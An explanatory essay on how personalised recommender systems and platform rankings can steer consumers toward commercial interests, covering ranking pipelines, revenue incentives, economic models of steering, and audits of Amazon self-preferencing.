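# Personalised recommendation and consumer autonomy: how algorithmic curation can steer choices toward commercial interests

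## How recommendations are made and who pays for them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as products in a shop, hotels on a booking site, songs or videos. It usually works by predicting how the user will respond to each item. The recommendation is personalised if the selection varies with data about the user. The firm that runs the system decides what people see first, and it often earns more from some of their choices than from others. This raises a question about consumer autonomy, meaning a person's ability to govern their own choices. For example, a traveller may assume that the first hotel on a page is the best match for their wishes when a higher commission helped to put it there.

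People still have good reason to use these systems. Amazon (2025), in a risk assessment prepared under the EU's Digital Services Act, reports that it offers European customers hundreds of millions of products, which without some organisation would be "an overwhelming selection". Nobody can read such a catalogue, and any display has to put something first. Shoppers can sort by price or review score, but only by one attribute at a time. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023) notes that a single attribute cannot capture complex preferences, such as a wish for a quiet, cheap room near the station. A poor order wastes people's time and may leave them with a worse product. It is therefore usually more useful to compare a recommendation with the one the person would have got from a system that served only their interests than with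 no recommendation at all. When the two recommendations differ because one option pays the recommender more, this is called commercial steering.

### One query, from catalogue to screen

*Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Target, the American retail chain, handles a search such as "toddler clothing". The catalogue holds tens of millions of products, too many to score while a shopper waits, so several search programs, called retrieval channels, each pull out a short list first. One channel matches the words of the query and another matches its meaning. Others give weight to new products, rising demand, the region or the season. The system then merges the lists and removes duplicates to form the candidate set.

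Later stages can only reorder the items they receive, so a product that drops out at this point cannot be recommended, whatever its merits. In the experiments of *Decision4Rec* (2026), a trained recommender selected its 30 best items for each user, and these included the item the user chose next for only 11.9 to 23.4 percent of users, depending on the domain. Thirty is a tight limit compared with Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, where a request typically has about a thousand candidates, according to Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *UGR*.

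Next comes prediction. Target's model is a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Its inputs include price, brand, availability, the channels' own scores, and how often shoppers recently clicked or bought the product after similar queries. The model learns to predict a weekly score for each pair of query and product:

$$L = P + bA + cC$$

Here $P$ counts the sessions that ended in a purchase of the product, $A$ those that stopped at adding it to the cart, and $C$ those that stopped at a click. The weight $b$ is total purchases divided by total cart additions across the training data, and $c$ is total purchases divided by total clicks. If, hypothetically, shoppers bought once for every four cart additions and once for every twenty clicks, a cart addition would count 0.25 and a click 0.05. A session in which the shopper only saw the product counts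 zero.

Target tested its rankers for two weeks on randomly assigned visitors, giving each version 5 percent of eligible search traffic. The version trained on this score raised conversion, the rate at which shoppers go on to buy, by 2.85 percent over the old method, which had mixed the channels' lists in fixed proportions. On less common queries, which make up two thirds of traffic, clicks fell by more than 2 percent while purchases rose. Those shoppers may have found the right product sooner, or the page may have held less that they wanted to explore, and it is impossible to tell which from a conversion rate.

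The system then sorts the candidates by score, applies business rules and returns the page. Staff set these rules to adjust the model's ranking, for instance to stop one brand from filling the screen. In the three-stage design that *E2E-GRec* (2025) presents as typical, firms add goals such as diversity, fairness and monetisation at this last stage. Taobao accounts for monetisation earlier, by adding the value of an advertisement to the recommendation score itself, so that paid and unpaid items are ranked on one scale.

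Finally, the system logs what it showed and what the shopper did, and the log becomes training data. Target used five weeks of these records, with three weeks to train the model, one to tune it and one to test it. The training set alone had about 60 million rows. But shoppers can only click on what an earlier ranking showed them, and Shao and colleagues examine how this affects training when some of the items are ads. Suppose a seller bid heavily to advertise a kettle last month, and it appeared near the top of many pages. A model that learns to imitate those pages will give the kettle a high recommendation score, as if users had preferred it. If the seller is still bidding, the current bid raises the kettle's ranking again. To correct for this, they add a component that absorbs the effect of past ad exposure during training, which engineers remove before the system goes live. In live tests,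 the whole redesign raised the value of goods sold by 2.10 percent, but this does not measure how much of the old advertising effect was removed.

### What the system knows and what it predicts

Target's ranker works from what shoppers in general did after a given query and uses no individual history. A firm can tilt a list toward its own interests even if it knows nothing about the person reading it.

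Most large platforms use personal data. Amazon names clicks, cart additions, purchases and the current query among its inputs. Booking.com's *How we work* (2025) lists past searches, existing reservations and the country from which the person is browsing. According to the same page, the system also learns from other customers. For example, if one person often books in Paris, Barcelona and Rome, and another books in those cities and also in Berlin and Madrid, the system may suggest Berlin and Madrid to the first. *OneMall* (2026) describes a more specific signal used for shopping on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, based on the user's recent clicks and purchases among items that share a tag with the item being considered.

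Companies can also use data from one service to personalise another. EU rules require Amazon to ask customers first. According to Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026), if a customer agrees, Amazon may use viewing history from its streaming service, Prime Video, to recommend products in its shop, and data from its voice assistant, Alexa, to personalise advertising on other services. A conversational assistant, a chatbot that recommends products in dialogue, can also use what the customer tells it. Someone who asks about prams may mention a budget, a due date and a bad back, which a click would not have revealed.

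The system uses such data to predict something it can later check against the log, usually a click or a purchase, or watch time on video services. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, observe that "find good items" is too vague a task until someone specifies what counts as good, and that in e-commerce a good recommendation may just be one that ends in a purchase. They contrast this with a system meant to help users make a decision, such as which hotel to choose, where judging a recommendation requires some understanding of the user's goals.

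Users would presumably want a system to predict their satisfaction, but that is the hardest outcome to observe. Ratings and reviews help, but many buyers leave none. Booking.com counts net bookings, meaning bookings minus cancellations, alongside clicks and gross bookings. Net bookings come a little closer to measuring satisfaction because they exclude choices that guests later reversed. But a completed stay shows only that the hotel was acceptable, not whether a better or cheaper one was listed further down the page. Many systems, *OneMall* among them, make several predictions for each item and combine them into one score, and someone at the firm has to decide how much each prediction should count.

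### Where the money comes from

Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, point out that a shop may want its recommender to increase the average basket size, a goal that customers may not share. They write that weighing such interests is standard practice in the industry, but that platforms are reluctant to discuss it. They treat Spotify's statement that the cost of content may influence its recommendations as a rarity.

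Commission is the simplest source of revenue. Booking.com owns no hotels, and each hotel pays it a share of the booking price after the guest's stay. This gives the company a reason to recommend well, because it earns nothing from a hotel that nobody books. But hotels in its Preferred Partner Program pay a higher rate, and Booking.com lists the size of the commission among the factors that can influence a hotel's rank. It says clicks and bookings often play a significant role, but it doesn't specify how much weight commission carries.

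Sponsored placement is a position or mention that a seller has paid for. Amazon labels such placements "Sponsored" and Booking.com labels them "Ad". The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority separates three ways of paying for rank:

- Sellers bid for a reserved spot at the top and pay for each click.
- Sellers join a partner programme and pay a higher commission for a lasting lift in the ordinary ranking.
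- Sellers switch a higher commission on and off to get a temporary lift, which they can aim at a particular group of customers.

In autumn 2020 the authority ran 785 searches on one large travel site, using a browser with no history, and collected listings from nearly 48,000 hotels. About 37 percent of the hotels had the lasting lift in ranking, compared with 85.5 percent of listings on the first page of results. Some of that gap is what the hotels were paying for, but some may exist because popular hotels, which would rank well anyway, were also more likely to join the programme.

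A third source is the operator's own brands. A retailer that sells its own batteries keeps the margin that would otherwise go to another manufacturer, so it has a motive to rank its own products above rivals that would serve the customer as well or better, a practice called self-preferencing.

Firms that want shoppers' attention paid Amazon $19.64 billion for advertising services in the third quarter of 2026, up 11 percent on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That was just under a tenth of Amazon's net sales of $201.94 billion, which is consistent with what the company insists to EU regulators, that advertising is not its main source of revenue. Most of the advertising in Amazon's European store consists of sponsored products and brands, typically chosen to match the shopper's search or the product page they are viewing. Free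 services that depend on advertising, now including ChatGPT for some of its users, instead gain from longer and more frequent visits, whichever product a person buys. This is one reason watch time is an attractive target.

### Four points at which a choice can be influenced

A firm with a stake in the outcome can influence which options appear, their order, how they are described and which one is the default. Researchers call these features collectively choice architecture.

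Users are least likely to notice when a platform leaves options out, because the page doesn't show what is missing. Some omissions are structural. Booking.com, for example, shows only hotels that have a contract with it. Others result from decisions about what to display. Waldfogel (2024) examined how Amazon's search results treated its own brands in the context of new EU rules on self-preferencing, and found that the gap in rank between those brands and other products shrank by more than ten positions. About three quarters of the change came from which products Amazon included in the displayed results and the rest from moving products up or down, so an audit that compared only the order of the same products would have missed most of it.

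Platforms discuss the order of results more openly than any other means of steering choices. When the British consumer site MoneySavingExpert (2019) checked 14 hotel booking sites, it found that eight took commercial factors into account in their default results. The Danish authority suggests that payment can easily influence a "recommended" list because the ranking blends dozens of inputs, which leaves users no visible rule to check it against. In a list sorted by lowest price, anyone could see that an expensive room at the top was an error.

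Description includes the words, pictures and badges attached to an option. On Booking.com, a thumbs-up icon marks hotels in the Preferred Partner Program. The company explains on its information page that these hotels pay a higher commission, but a traveller who hasn't read that page could easily take the icon as a rating of quality.

A default is what a person gets by doing nothing, such as the order in which a site first sorts its offers. The travel agency eDreams acknowledges that agreements with partners may influence where it places similar offers, though only among those that are already competitive and fit the search, and it reminds customers that they can re-sort. On Booking.com, the factors behind the original order can still break ties after a customer re-sorts. Defaults also exist within a single offer. When several sellers have the same deal, the comparison site momondo shows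 them all but highlights one, and a seller can win that spot by paying more per click. Expedia sometimes puts together a complete holiday package and lets the customer change any part. Many people will welcome the saved effort, and the parts they leave unchanged are Expedia's selection.

### Lists, assistants and agents

With a ranked list, the shopper makes the final choice and can scroll, compare prices and skip the items marked as ads. A conversational assistant may name two or three products out of thousands and give reasons for them in fluent prose. It selects, orders and describes the products in a single answer, and the user sees little of what it passed over. An AI agent, a language-model system that uses tools to act for a person, can search, compare and pay. The person may see only the finished purchase or a request to approve it, so the agent's pick works as a default. Delegation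 saves the most effort when there are the most options to compare, but that is also when the shopper is least able to check the result.

The commercial targets of the older systems can carry over into the new ones. *Probe-then-Plan* (2026) describes a language model that plans product searches inside an online shop. During training, the model proposes several plans for a query, the shop's search engine runs each one, and the model receives a reward equal to the average predicted chance that shoppers will buy the items found. Items below a set level of relevance to the query add nothing to the reward, while the rest add more the higher their predicted chance of being bought.

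## Commercial steering and when it pays

A recommendation system steers consumers commercially when the seller's financial interests lead it to recommend something different from what a system serving only the consumer would. The comparison must assume the same catalogue and data, so that errors caused by missing information don't count as steering. For example, a booking site may recommend a hotel without a lift to a wheelchair user because it has no record that the guest uses a wheelchair. If the hotel that pays the highest commission also suits the guest best, both systems rank it first and there is no steering. A system serving only the consumer would also sometimes recommend buying nothing, whereas shops rarely make that recommendation.

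Netflix was a borderline case of commercial steering when it rented out DVDs. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) reports that if the film that best fitted a customer was out of stock or running low, the system recommended another. This looks harmless when the film was out of stock, since the customer couldn't have got it anyway. But if copies were left and Netflix was holding them back to save money, the customer got a second choice for the company's benefit.

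Several other practices can look like steering. With personalised pricing, for example, a firm charges two people different amounts for the same room, and it can do so without changing the order of the list either person sees.

Popularity bias skews recommendations without anyone paying for it. Bestsellers get the most clicks, so a system that learns from clicks recommends them even to people who would prefer something obscure. Those people may lose as much as they would from commercial steering, but they need a better model, and a rule about commissions would not help them. Popularity bias and steering can be hard to tell apart once a paid boost has ended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75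 percent among users who got the boosted videos, and their use of the platform stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The paper's explanation is that the system learned from users' responses that they liked celebrity videos, and then served them. This was a public-service campaign, but platforms also boost brand-sponsored videos. If a brand's videos still rank high after its contract ends, that may be a lingering effect of the paid boost, or the system may have found something people like.

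A paid placement can also help the buyer. A new hotel with no reviews may be the best match for a guest, but the system might never show it without an ad. Bergemann and Bonatti (2024), in *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, model a platform that sells targeted ads and find that the campaign that earns it the most matches products to tastes efficiently. Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou, in *Prominence and consumer search*, assume that every shopper looks at one prominent firm first. If all firms offer the same quality, this typically lowers consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. If quality varies, the best firm has the most to gain from the top spot, and consumers are better off when it gets it. Shoppers therefore can't tell from a "Sponsored" label whether the paid placement left them worse off.

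### A score with the margin in it

A simple formula makes the comparison exact. Suppose the platform ranks options by

$$s = u + \lambda m$$

where $u$ is the option's value to the consumer after paying the price, $m$ is the platform's margin on the sale, and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to that margin. A system that serves only the consumer has $\lambda = 0$.

Suppose hotel A has $u = 30$ and $m = 10$, and hotel B has $u = 26$ and $m = 20$. At $\lambda = 0$, hotel A ranks first. At $\lambda = 0.4$, both score 34, and above that B ranks first. A guest who then books B instead of A loses 4, and the platform earns an extra 10.

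A platform can give some weight to its margin without steering this guest. At $\lambda = 0.1$, B's extra margin makes up for only 1 point of lost value, so A still ranks first. In general, moving a consumer from one option to another can reduce the value they get by at most $\lambda$ times the difference in margins. eDreams makes roughly this claim when it says that its partner agreements affect only the placing of similar offers.

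The platform gains more here than the guest loses, so a discount could leave both better off. With 7 off hotel B, the guest would have 33 instead of 30 and the platform 13 instead of 10. Economists would therefore call B the efficient choice, but the guest benefits only if the platform actually gives the discount. If B's margin were 12, B would rank first only with a $\lambda$ above 2, and the guest would then lose more from steering than the platform gained.

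A system trained to maximise revenue will behave as if it had a $\lambda$, even if nobody wrote one into the code. So will a system whose staff raise certain scores by hand.

### The restraint of reputation

A platform that recommends badly may lose its customers. Suppose a steered guest notices with probability $q$ and then leaves for good, which costs the platform 200 in future business. Steering the guest to hotel B earns 10 now and loses $200q$ on average, so it pays only when $q$ is below 5 percent.

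People presumably notice a bad recommendation more often than one that is only slightly worse than the best. If $q$ rises by one percentage point for each point of value the guest loses, each lost point costs the platform 2 on average. The platform will then rank hotels by $m + 2u$, which gives the same order as $u + 0.5m$. Its $\lambda$ is therefore 0.5, and hotel B ranks first. If a lost customer cost 400, $\lambda$ would be 0.25 and hotel A would rank first. In this model, a platform's $\lambda$ depends on how much repeat business is worth to it and how easily its customers can spot a poor recommendation.

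*The Market for Online Influence* (2018) describes a similar restraint on people who recommend products on social media. In its model, paid endorsements bring in money but reduce followers' engagement, and marketers pay less for followers who don't engage. The restraint works better when buyers can check the advice before they pay. In *Influencing search*, Janssen and Williams (2024) find that an influencer can leave consumers better off even though a firm pays for the recommendation, because followers who inspect the product and dislike it will look elsewhere. This gives the influencer a reason to be honest. Inspection would help less with a hotel room, which guests usually see only after booking.

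Now suppose that users differ. Half of them rarely compare sites and notice steering 2 percent of the time, and the other half check carefully and notice 10 percent of the time. The platform has 1,000 users and can steer each of them once:

| Whom the platform steers | Extra margin | Users who leave | Cost of losing them | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 60 | 12,000 | −2,000 |
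| Only those who rarely notice | 5,000 | 10 | 2,000 | +3,000 |

If the platform can't tell careful users from careless ones, its best policy is to steer no one, so the careful users unknowingly protect the careless ones. Personalisation removes that protection. To identify careful users, the platform might look at who re-sorts by price or who leaves to compare and comes back, behaviour that need not indicate which hotel a person would like. It could also estimate what each customer is worth. For someone whose future business is worth only 50, steering is profitable up to a $q$ of 20 percent, so occasional visitors may get worse recommendations than regulars. An auditor who tests the site with a careful-looking profile could miss the steering.

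The same data also improve the platform's estimate of $u$. If better matching gains every user 5 points and steering takes 4 from half of them, everyone is still better off than without personalisation. Half of them have nevertheless been steered, because a system that served only their interests would have used the same data and left them with all 5 points.

### When people expect to be diverted

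Users who expect poor recommendations may stay away, and Hagiu and Jullien model this trade-off. In their model, a platform can tell which of two stores each shopper would prefer, but the shopper can't. The platform announces how often it will send people to their preferred store first, and it earns money on every store visit. Shoppers sent to the wrong store look around, perhaps buy something, and then go on to the right one. They lose time and effort but, unlike the guest in hotel B, reach their first choice.

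Suppose a visit to the preferred store is worth 10 to a shopper and a visit to the other store is worth 2. The effort of each visit ranges from 0 to 10 on the same scale, spread evenly across 100 shoppers. The 20 shoppers whose effort is below 2 will visit both stores regardless. If the platform always gives accurate directions, the other 80 make one visit each. If it misdirects one in five, those whose effort is above about 8.7 stop coming. That leaves about 67 shoppers, who make 80 visits in total because those who are misdirected visit both stores.

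With these numbers, diversion earns the platform nothing extra if both stores pay it the same amount per visit. If the preferred store pays 1 and the other pays 2, revenue from this group rises from 80 to about 93. If the preferred store pays 2 and the other pays 1, revenue falls from 160 to about 147. Platforms therefore have the strongest incentive to divert people when most of their revenue comes from something other than what people came for. Hagiu and Jullien give the example of fashion magazines, where readers want articles but advertisers provide most of the profit, and the table of contents is notoriously hard to find.

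In this model, diversion always harms consumers directly. It can also help them indirectly, because the extra visits may keep less popular stores in business and push stores to cut their prices. The result also depends on shoppers knowing how accurate the directions are. If they couldn't observe this, the platform would always have an incentive to misdirect a few more of them. Shoppers would expect this, so the directions couldn't remain more accurate than a coin toss.

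Competition between platforms does not always reduce diversion. If both stores are available on two similar platforms and each shopper uses only one, the platforms compete for shoppers and direct them with full accuracy. If each store joins only one platform and shoppers use both, the platforms compete for stores, and stores often profit from some diversion. In later work on rival platforms, Hagiu and Jullien find that platforms that charge consumers for access have weaker incentives to divert them than platforms that can't. But competition among platforms that charge consumers leaves diversion at the level a monopolist would choose.

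### How sellers respond to a biased ranking

The hotel example treats each hotel's value as fixed, but hotels can change their prices and quality in response to the ranking. If hotel B raises its price by 5 to pay for its commission, everyone who books it loses 5, including people who would have chosen it anyway.

Armstrong and Zhou (2011), in *Paying for prominence*, show that the effect on customers depends on what sellers offer in return for being seen first. When sellers pay a salesman commission, he promotes the product with the highest commission and steers uninformed customers toward the more expensive one. On a price comparison site where people check products from the cheapest up, a seller is seen first by charging less. Prices in that market are lower when searching takes more effort, because being seen first is then worth more to sellers.

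Many recommenders care about both price and commission, since they earn nothing if the price puts buyers off. *Intermediation and Steering* finds that steering still raises commissions and prices in this case. Prices even rise with the number of competing firms, presumably because more firms bid for the same recommendation. Consumers gain from the intermediary only if searching without it would be hard enough, as it may well be for someone choosing among thousands of hotels.

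Whether bias harms consumers can also depend on how the favoured seller makes its money. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, call the interests of sellers and consumers congruent if a better deal for the consumer also earns the seller more, and conflicting if it earns the seller less. For example, if a platform favours a free video channel funded by advertising, the channel can expect a larger audience and has more reason to invest in good programmes. In the congruent case, according to the working-paper version, the favoured firm invests more than its rival, and consumers can be better off than with no bias. In the conflicting case, it charges higher prices and consumers lose. Hotels probably involve some of each, since a hotel with more bookings can afford to renovate and can also charge more.

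The favoured seller may be the platform itself. *What's In the Box?* (Dendorfer and Seibel, 2025) reports that theoretical studies of such self-preferencing generally find, with one exception, that it harms consumers, but disagree about whether it is profitable for the platform.

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, give commissions their best defence. Two firms, A and B, pay an adviser commissions of $f_A$ and $f_B$ for each sale. The adviser can judge which product is likely to suit the customer and gains an extra $w$ if the customer buys the right one. This $w$ can come from conscience, from the threat of a fine or from the adviser's reputation. If $b$ is the adviser's estimate of the chance that A is the better match, recommending A brings $f_A + bw$ and recommending B brings $f_B + (1-b)w$. The adviser therefore recommends A whenever

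$$b \geq \frac{1}{2} - \frac{f_A - f_B}{2w}$$

If A pays 20 more than B and $w$ is 100, the adviser will recommend A even when A has only a 40 percent chance of being the better match. If $w$ is 40, a 25 percent chance is enough. A low $w$ has the same effect as a high $\lambda$ in the hotel example.

Commissions sway the adviser only when they differ. Two firms with equal costs end up paying the same commission, so the adviser recommends whichever product fits the customer better, however large the payments are. If one firm can make its product more cheaply, it pays a higher commission and wins more sales. Some tilt toward that firm is efficient because its product costs less to make, but an adviser who cares a lot about suitability tilts too little, and one who cares little tilts too much. Forcing the adviser to disclose commissions reduces the tilt, which lowers efficiency if the adviser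 cares a lot about suitability and raises it if the adviser cares little.

Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011) presents this as good news for consumers, but the model doesn't support that. In the model, firms set the price equal to what the recommended product is worth to customers on average, so the efficiency gains go to the firms and the adviser.

The balance between equal firms also depends on the commission being a flat amount per sale. *When Liability is Not Enough* (2022) shows that bonuses tied to sales volume bias advice even if the firms are identical. For example, an adviser who gets a bonus for the hundredth sale of a product has a strong reason to recommend it to the hundredth customer, whatever that customer needs. If customers are wary, however, commissions can motivate an adviser to learn which product suits each person, as Inderst and Ottaviani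 (2012) find in *How (not) to pay for advice*.

### What the platform can do with better data

A platform with good data may be able to predict that a particular person will dislike a product. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) work out when the platform would recommend it to them anyway. Suppose 90 flexible buyers would each value a product at 90. Of another 60 picky buyers, half would value it at 110 and half at 30, and only the firm can tell which are which. The product costs 75 to supply and sells for 90.

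If the firm recommends honestly, the 30 well-matched picky buyers gain 20 each, or 600 in total. A mismatched buyer who follows a recommendation loses 60. The firm can therefore also recommend the product to up to ten mismatched picky buyers, earning 15 on each, before its recommendations leave picky buyers worse off on average. The buyers in this model know the firm's policy. With ten mismatches, they still follow the recommendation because they break even on average, although a quarter of the picky buyers who do so will regret it.

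Steering pays only if picky buyers are a small enough share of the market. If there are many, the firm does better by recommending honestly and charging them 110. It would also recommend honestly if it could set personal prices, charging 110 to picky buyers who will love the product and 90 to flexible ones. Nobody would then buy a bad match, though the firm would take the whole gain from every sale. A rule requiring honest recommendations works well when picky buyers are few, but it can backfire when their share is somewhat larger, because the seller may raise its marketplace price and leave flexible buyers to use the seller's own, less convenient site.

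In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024), users are less well informed and learn how good a product is by using it. They normally discover after a while that a product is bad, but a "glossy" one seems fine until its initial appeal fades. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins, then earn money from in-game purchases. Users know that glossy products exist, but the platform can use data on similar people to identify which products will be glossy for a given user.

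Suppose half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy, meaning their flaws are harder to notice. Someone who has used a product long enough to expose any ordinary bad one, and has noticed nothing wrong, should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is good, and will pay accordingly. If the platform deliberately picked a glossy product for them, the chance that it is good is actually zero.

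When gloss wears off quickly, this trick earns the platform little. The platform does better by using the data to guide people to good products, which benefits both sides. When gloss lasts, profits rise and users end up worse off than before the platform had the data. A larger catalogue then hurts users more, because it contains more glossy products. Long-lasting gloss has the same effect as a low $q$ in the hotel example, because in both cases people take a long time to find out that they chose badly.

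The harm depends on users not realising how much the platform has learned about them. Users who did realise could treat any offer other than the product they already thought best as a sign of manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the platform could then make no use of its extra information. This would protect users from glossy products but also deprive them of the good recommendations that the data make possible. Warnings might not make users this suspicious, however. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a Brookings Institution summary of the research, says it is unclear whether telling users about manipulation would significantly change what they do.

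## How bias in marketplace rankings is measured

Outsiders can't look up a platform's $\lambda$, the weight it gives to its own margin, so they have to infer bias from which products appear, in what order and, with some guesswork, how well they sell. Economists have used this information mainly to look for self-preferencing on Amazon, where the company's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, appear beside other companies' products. Counting how often Amazon's brands come first is weak evidence of bias, because they may be cheap and good. Researchers therefore use three tests to work out which rank those brands would have earned on merit.

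### Comparing similar products

The simplest test compares the platform's own products with rivals that look the same on paper. A researcher collects search results, notes each product's features and estimates an equation such as

$$r_j = a + bX_j + \psi d_j + e_j$$

$r_j$ is the rank of product $j$, with 1 at the top of the page, and $X_j$ stands for its price, star rating, delivery speed and other visible features. $d_j$ is 1 for the platform's own products and 0 for the rest, and $e_j$ is the part of the rank that the equation doesn't explain. If $\psi$ is −4, the platform's own products rank four positions higher than rivals with the same features.

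This rank comparison needs only public data, but it assumes that $X_j$ includes everything that ought to affect rank. If Amazon knows that buyers rarely return its batteries but the researcher doesn't, the batteries' good position will look like favouritism. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2023) simulated markets in which a platform ranked products by two features and the researcher could see only one. The rank comparison gave the right answer in 78 percent of cases overall, but in only 13 percent of those where the platform was neutral. The platform's products had the same average rank, 14, in a simulation where the platform strongly favoured them and in one where they were better in a way the researcher couldn't see.

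### Comparing sales at the same rank

In an outcome test, researchers compare how products perform after the platform has ranked them, so they don't have to list every feature that went into the ranking. A neutral platform should give two products the same rank only if it expects them to do equally well there. If its own products regularly sell less than rivals' products at the same rank and price, it has probably ranked its own too high.

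Suppose a platform's own-brand product sells 40 units at rank 3, and a rival with the same price sells 55 at that rank. To express this gap as a number of positions, the researcher first has to remove the effect of rank on sales. If rank 3 doubles what a product would sell far down the page, the underlying sales are 20 and 27.5. If rivals with underlying sales of 20 usually appear at rank 9, the own-brand product is ranked six positions too high.

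An own-brand product with 40 sales and a rival with 55 can both rank third even without favouritism. Two products can't both be third in one list, so the figures must come from different searches or different days. If the own brand was third among umbrellas and the rival third among phone chargers, the gap may exist only because more people buy chargers. The rival may also have customers who don't depend on the ranking. If 20 of its 55 buyers followed a link from the manufacturer's website, the search page brought it only 35 sales, fewer than the own brand's 40, and the ranking would appear to favour the rival instead.

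The test can also miss favouritism. If the platform puts a badge on its own-brand product and the badge raises sales from 40 to 55, the two products look equally deserving of rank 3.

In Reimers and Waldfogel's simulations, the outcome test was right in 98 percent of cases. But they built the simulated markets so that position affected every product's sales in the same way and no buyers came from elsewhere. The result therefore shows how well the test works when its assumptions hold.

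### Asking whether a better order exists

For their third test, Reimers and Waldfogel define a ranking as biased if, whatever weights are given to consumer and seller surplus, some other order of the same products would produce a higher weighted sum of the two. Seller surplus is what sellers earn beyond their costs.

For example, suppose a platform must choose which of three ebooks to put first, and supplying a copy costs nothing:

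| Ebook | Price | Buyers if first | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| C (the platform's own) | 4 | 30 | 120 |

In the model, the book that would attract the most buyers at its price also gives consumers the most surplus, so A is best for consumers, while B is best for sellers. A platform can rank either first without bias, depending on whose interests it favours. C is worse than A for both consumers and sellers, so no weighting of their interests would justify ranking it first.

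This definition of bias does not cover all commercial steering. A platform that takes the same percentage of every sale earns the most by putting B first. If it does so for that reason, it steers consumers away from A for its own gain, but its ranking would still pass the test.

To apply the definition, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate how much consumers like each product and then remove the effect of position. This requires seeing the same product at different ranks, such as an ebook that was second one day and twentieth another. They then look for the weights that best reproduce the platform's order from a score

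$$I_j = \kappa_1 \ln p_j + \kappa_2 \delta_j + \psi d_j$$

where $p_j$ is the price, $\delta_j$ is the product's appeal to consumers regardless of position, and $d_j$ again marks the platform's own products. A platform with $\kappa_1 = 0$ and no bias ranks purely for consumers, while one with $\kappa_1 = \kappa_2$ maximises revenue. Finally, they set $\psi$ to zero, rank the products again and calculate what consumers and sellers would gain.

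The calculation depends on estimating appeal correctly. It also holds prices fixed when the order changes, although sellers may well adjust their prices in response to a new ranking. The thesis *Essays on Economic Design* argues that Reimers and Waldfogel's test for bias remains valid when prices respond, provided they settle at a point where, roughly, no seller would prefer to swap positions with the seller ranked next to it.

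Reimers and Waldfogel tried the tests on Amazon's Kindle Daily Deal page, which promotes about 50 ebooks each day. Amazon's publishing arm supplied about a sixth of the titles between April and July 2022. Its titles sold 64 copies on average, against 139 for the others, but ranked higher, with an average position of 17.5 against 26.5. Reimers and Waldfogel also checked Spotify's New Music Friday playlists from 2017 for bias toward major record labels, which had stakes in the company.

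| Products | Rank comparison | Outcome test | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's ebooks | 5 positions too high | 43 too high | 24 too high |
| Major-label songs | 1 position too high | 4 too low | No estimate, as songs had no individual prices |

The outcome test's figure of 43 places means little more than "near the bottom", because an ebook at rank 17 can't fall that far on a list of 50. The sales data are also doubtful because they are estimated from Amazon's bestseller ranks and may not separate sales from loans through the Kindle Unlimited subscription, which includes nearly all of Amazon's own titles. On Spotify, the two tests give different answers even about the direction of the bias. Labels' publicity elsewhere may have brought their songs extra listeners, which would look like bias against them in the outcome test.

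Reimers and Waldfogel estimate with the full model that favouring Amazon's ebooks reduced consumer surplus by 3.3 percent and total revenue by 5.3 percent. They present these figures more as an illustration of the method than as a finding about Amazon. The tests consistently showed a small bias against chain hotels in Expedia's 2013 listings.

### What the audits of Amazon search found

Amazon doesn't publish sales for each product, so most audits compare product rankings instead. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States in 2022 and used a browser extension to record what they saw. The data covered 3,019 real searches by 184 people, including any personalised results. Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 positions higher than other products in the same search. The gap was 3.8 positions after the team adjusted for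 price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the title matched the search words.

Sponsored products ranked 6.6 positions higher than similar unpaid ones, so Amazon's brands got nearly 60 percent of the prominence of a paid placement. Across versions of the analysis, the figure ranged from 30 to 60 percent. To check whether shoppers' liking for familiar names could explain the gap, the team also marked 86 well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, and found no clear advantage for them.

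In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) found a much larger gap of 24 positions. He ran 100 popular searches, such as "AA batteries" and "yoga mat", every week on 22 national Amazon sites from June 2023 to March 2024, and analysed more than 8 million listings. He could adjust for fewer features than Farronato and colleagues, and his only measure of delivery speed was eligibility for Amazon's Prime service. His lists were also about twice as long, which leaves more room for large differences in rank. Still, few of the 142 other common brands in his data had an advantage close to Amazon's.

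Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no evidence of self-preferencing. Their data are older, from May 2020 to January 2021, and cover Germany, France and Britain. A data firm ran a million anonymous searches a day. From these it calculated each product's visibility, which gives more weight to popular searches and to positions that people are likely to click. Jürgensmeier and Skiera counted only unpaid results and made two comparisons:

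- They followed 2,276 products for which the default seller was sometimes Amazon and sometimes another firm. In seven of eight samples, visibility didn't differ significantly between the two. Among French bestsellers, it was 4.9 percent higher when Amazon was the seller.
- They compared 749 Amazon Basics products with similar products that other firms sold under their own labels. In all three countries, Amazon's were 46 to 50 percent less visible than their features would predict.

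The French result may be due to chance. Eight independent tests at the 5 percent significance level will show at least one difference by chance about a third of the time. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also ran the outcome test, using sales ranks, and again found no evidence that Amazon favoured itself.

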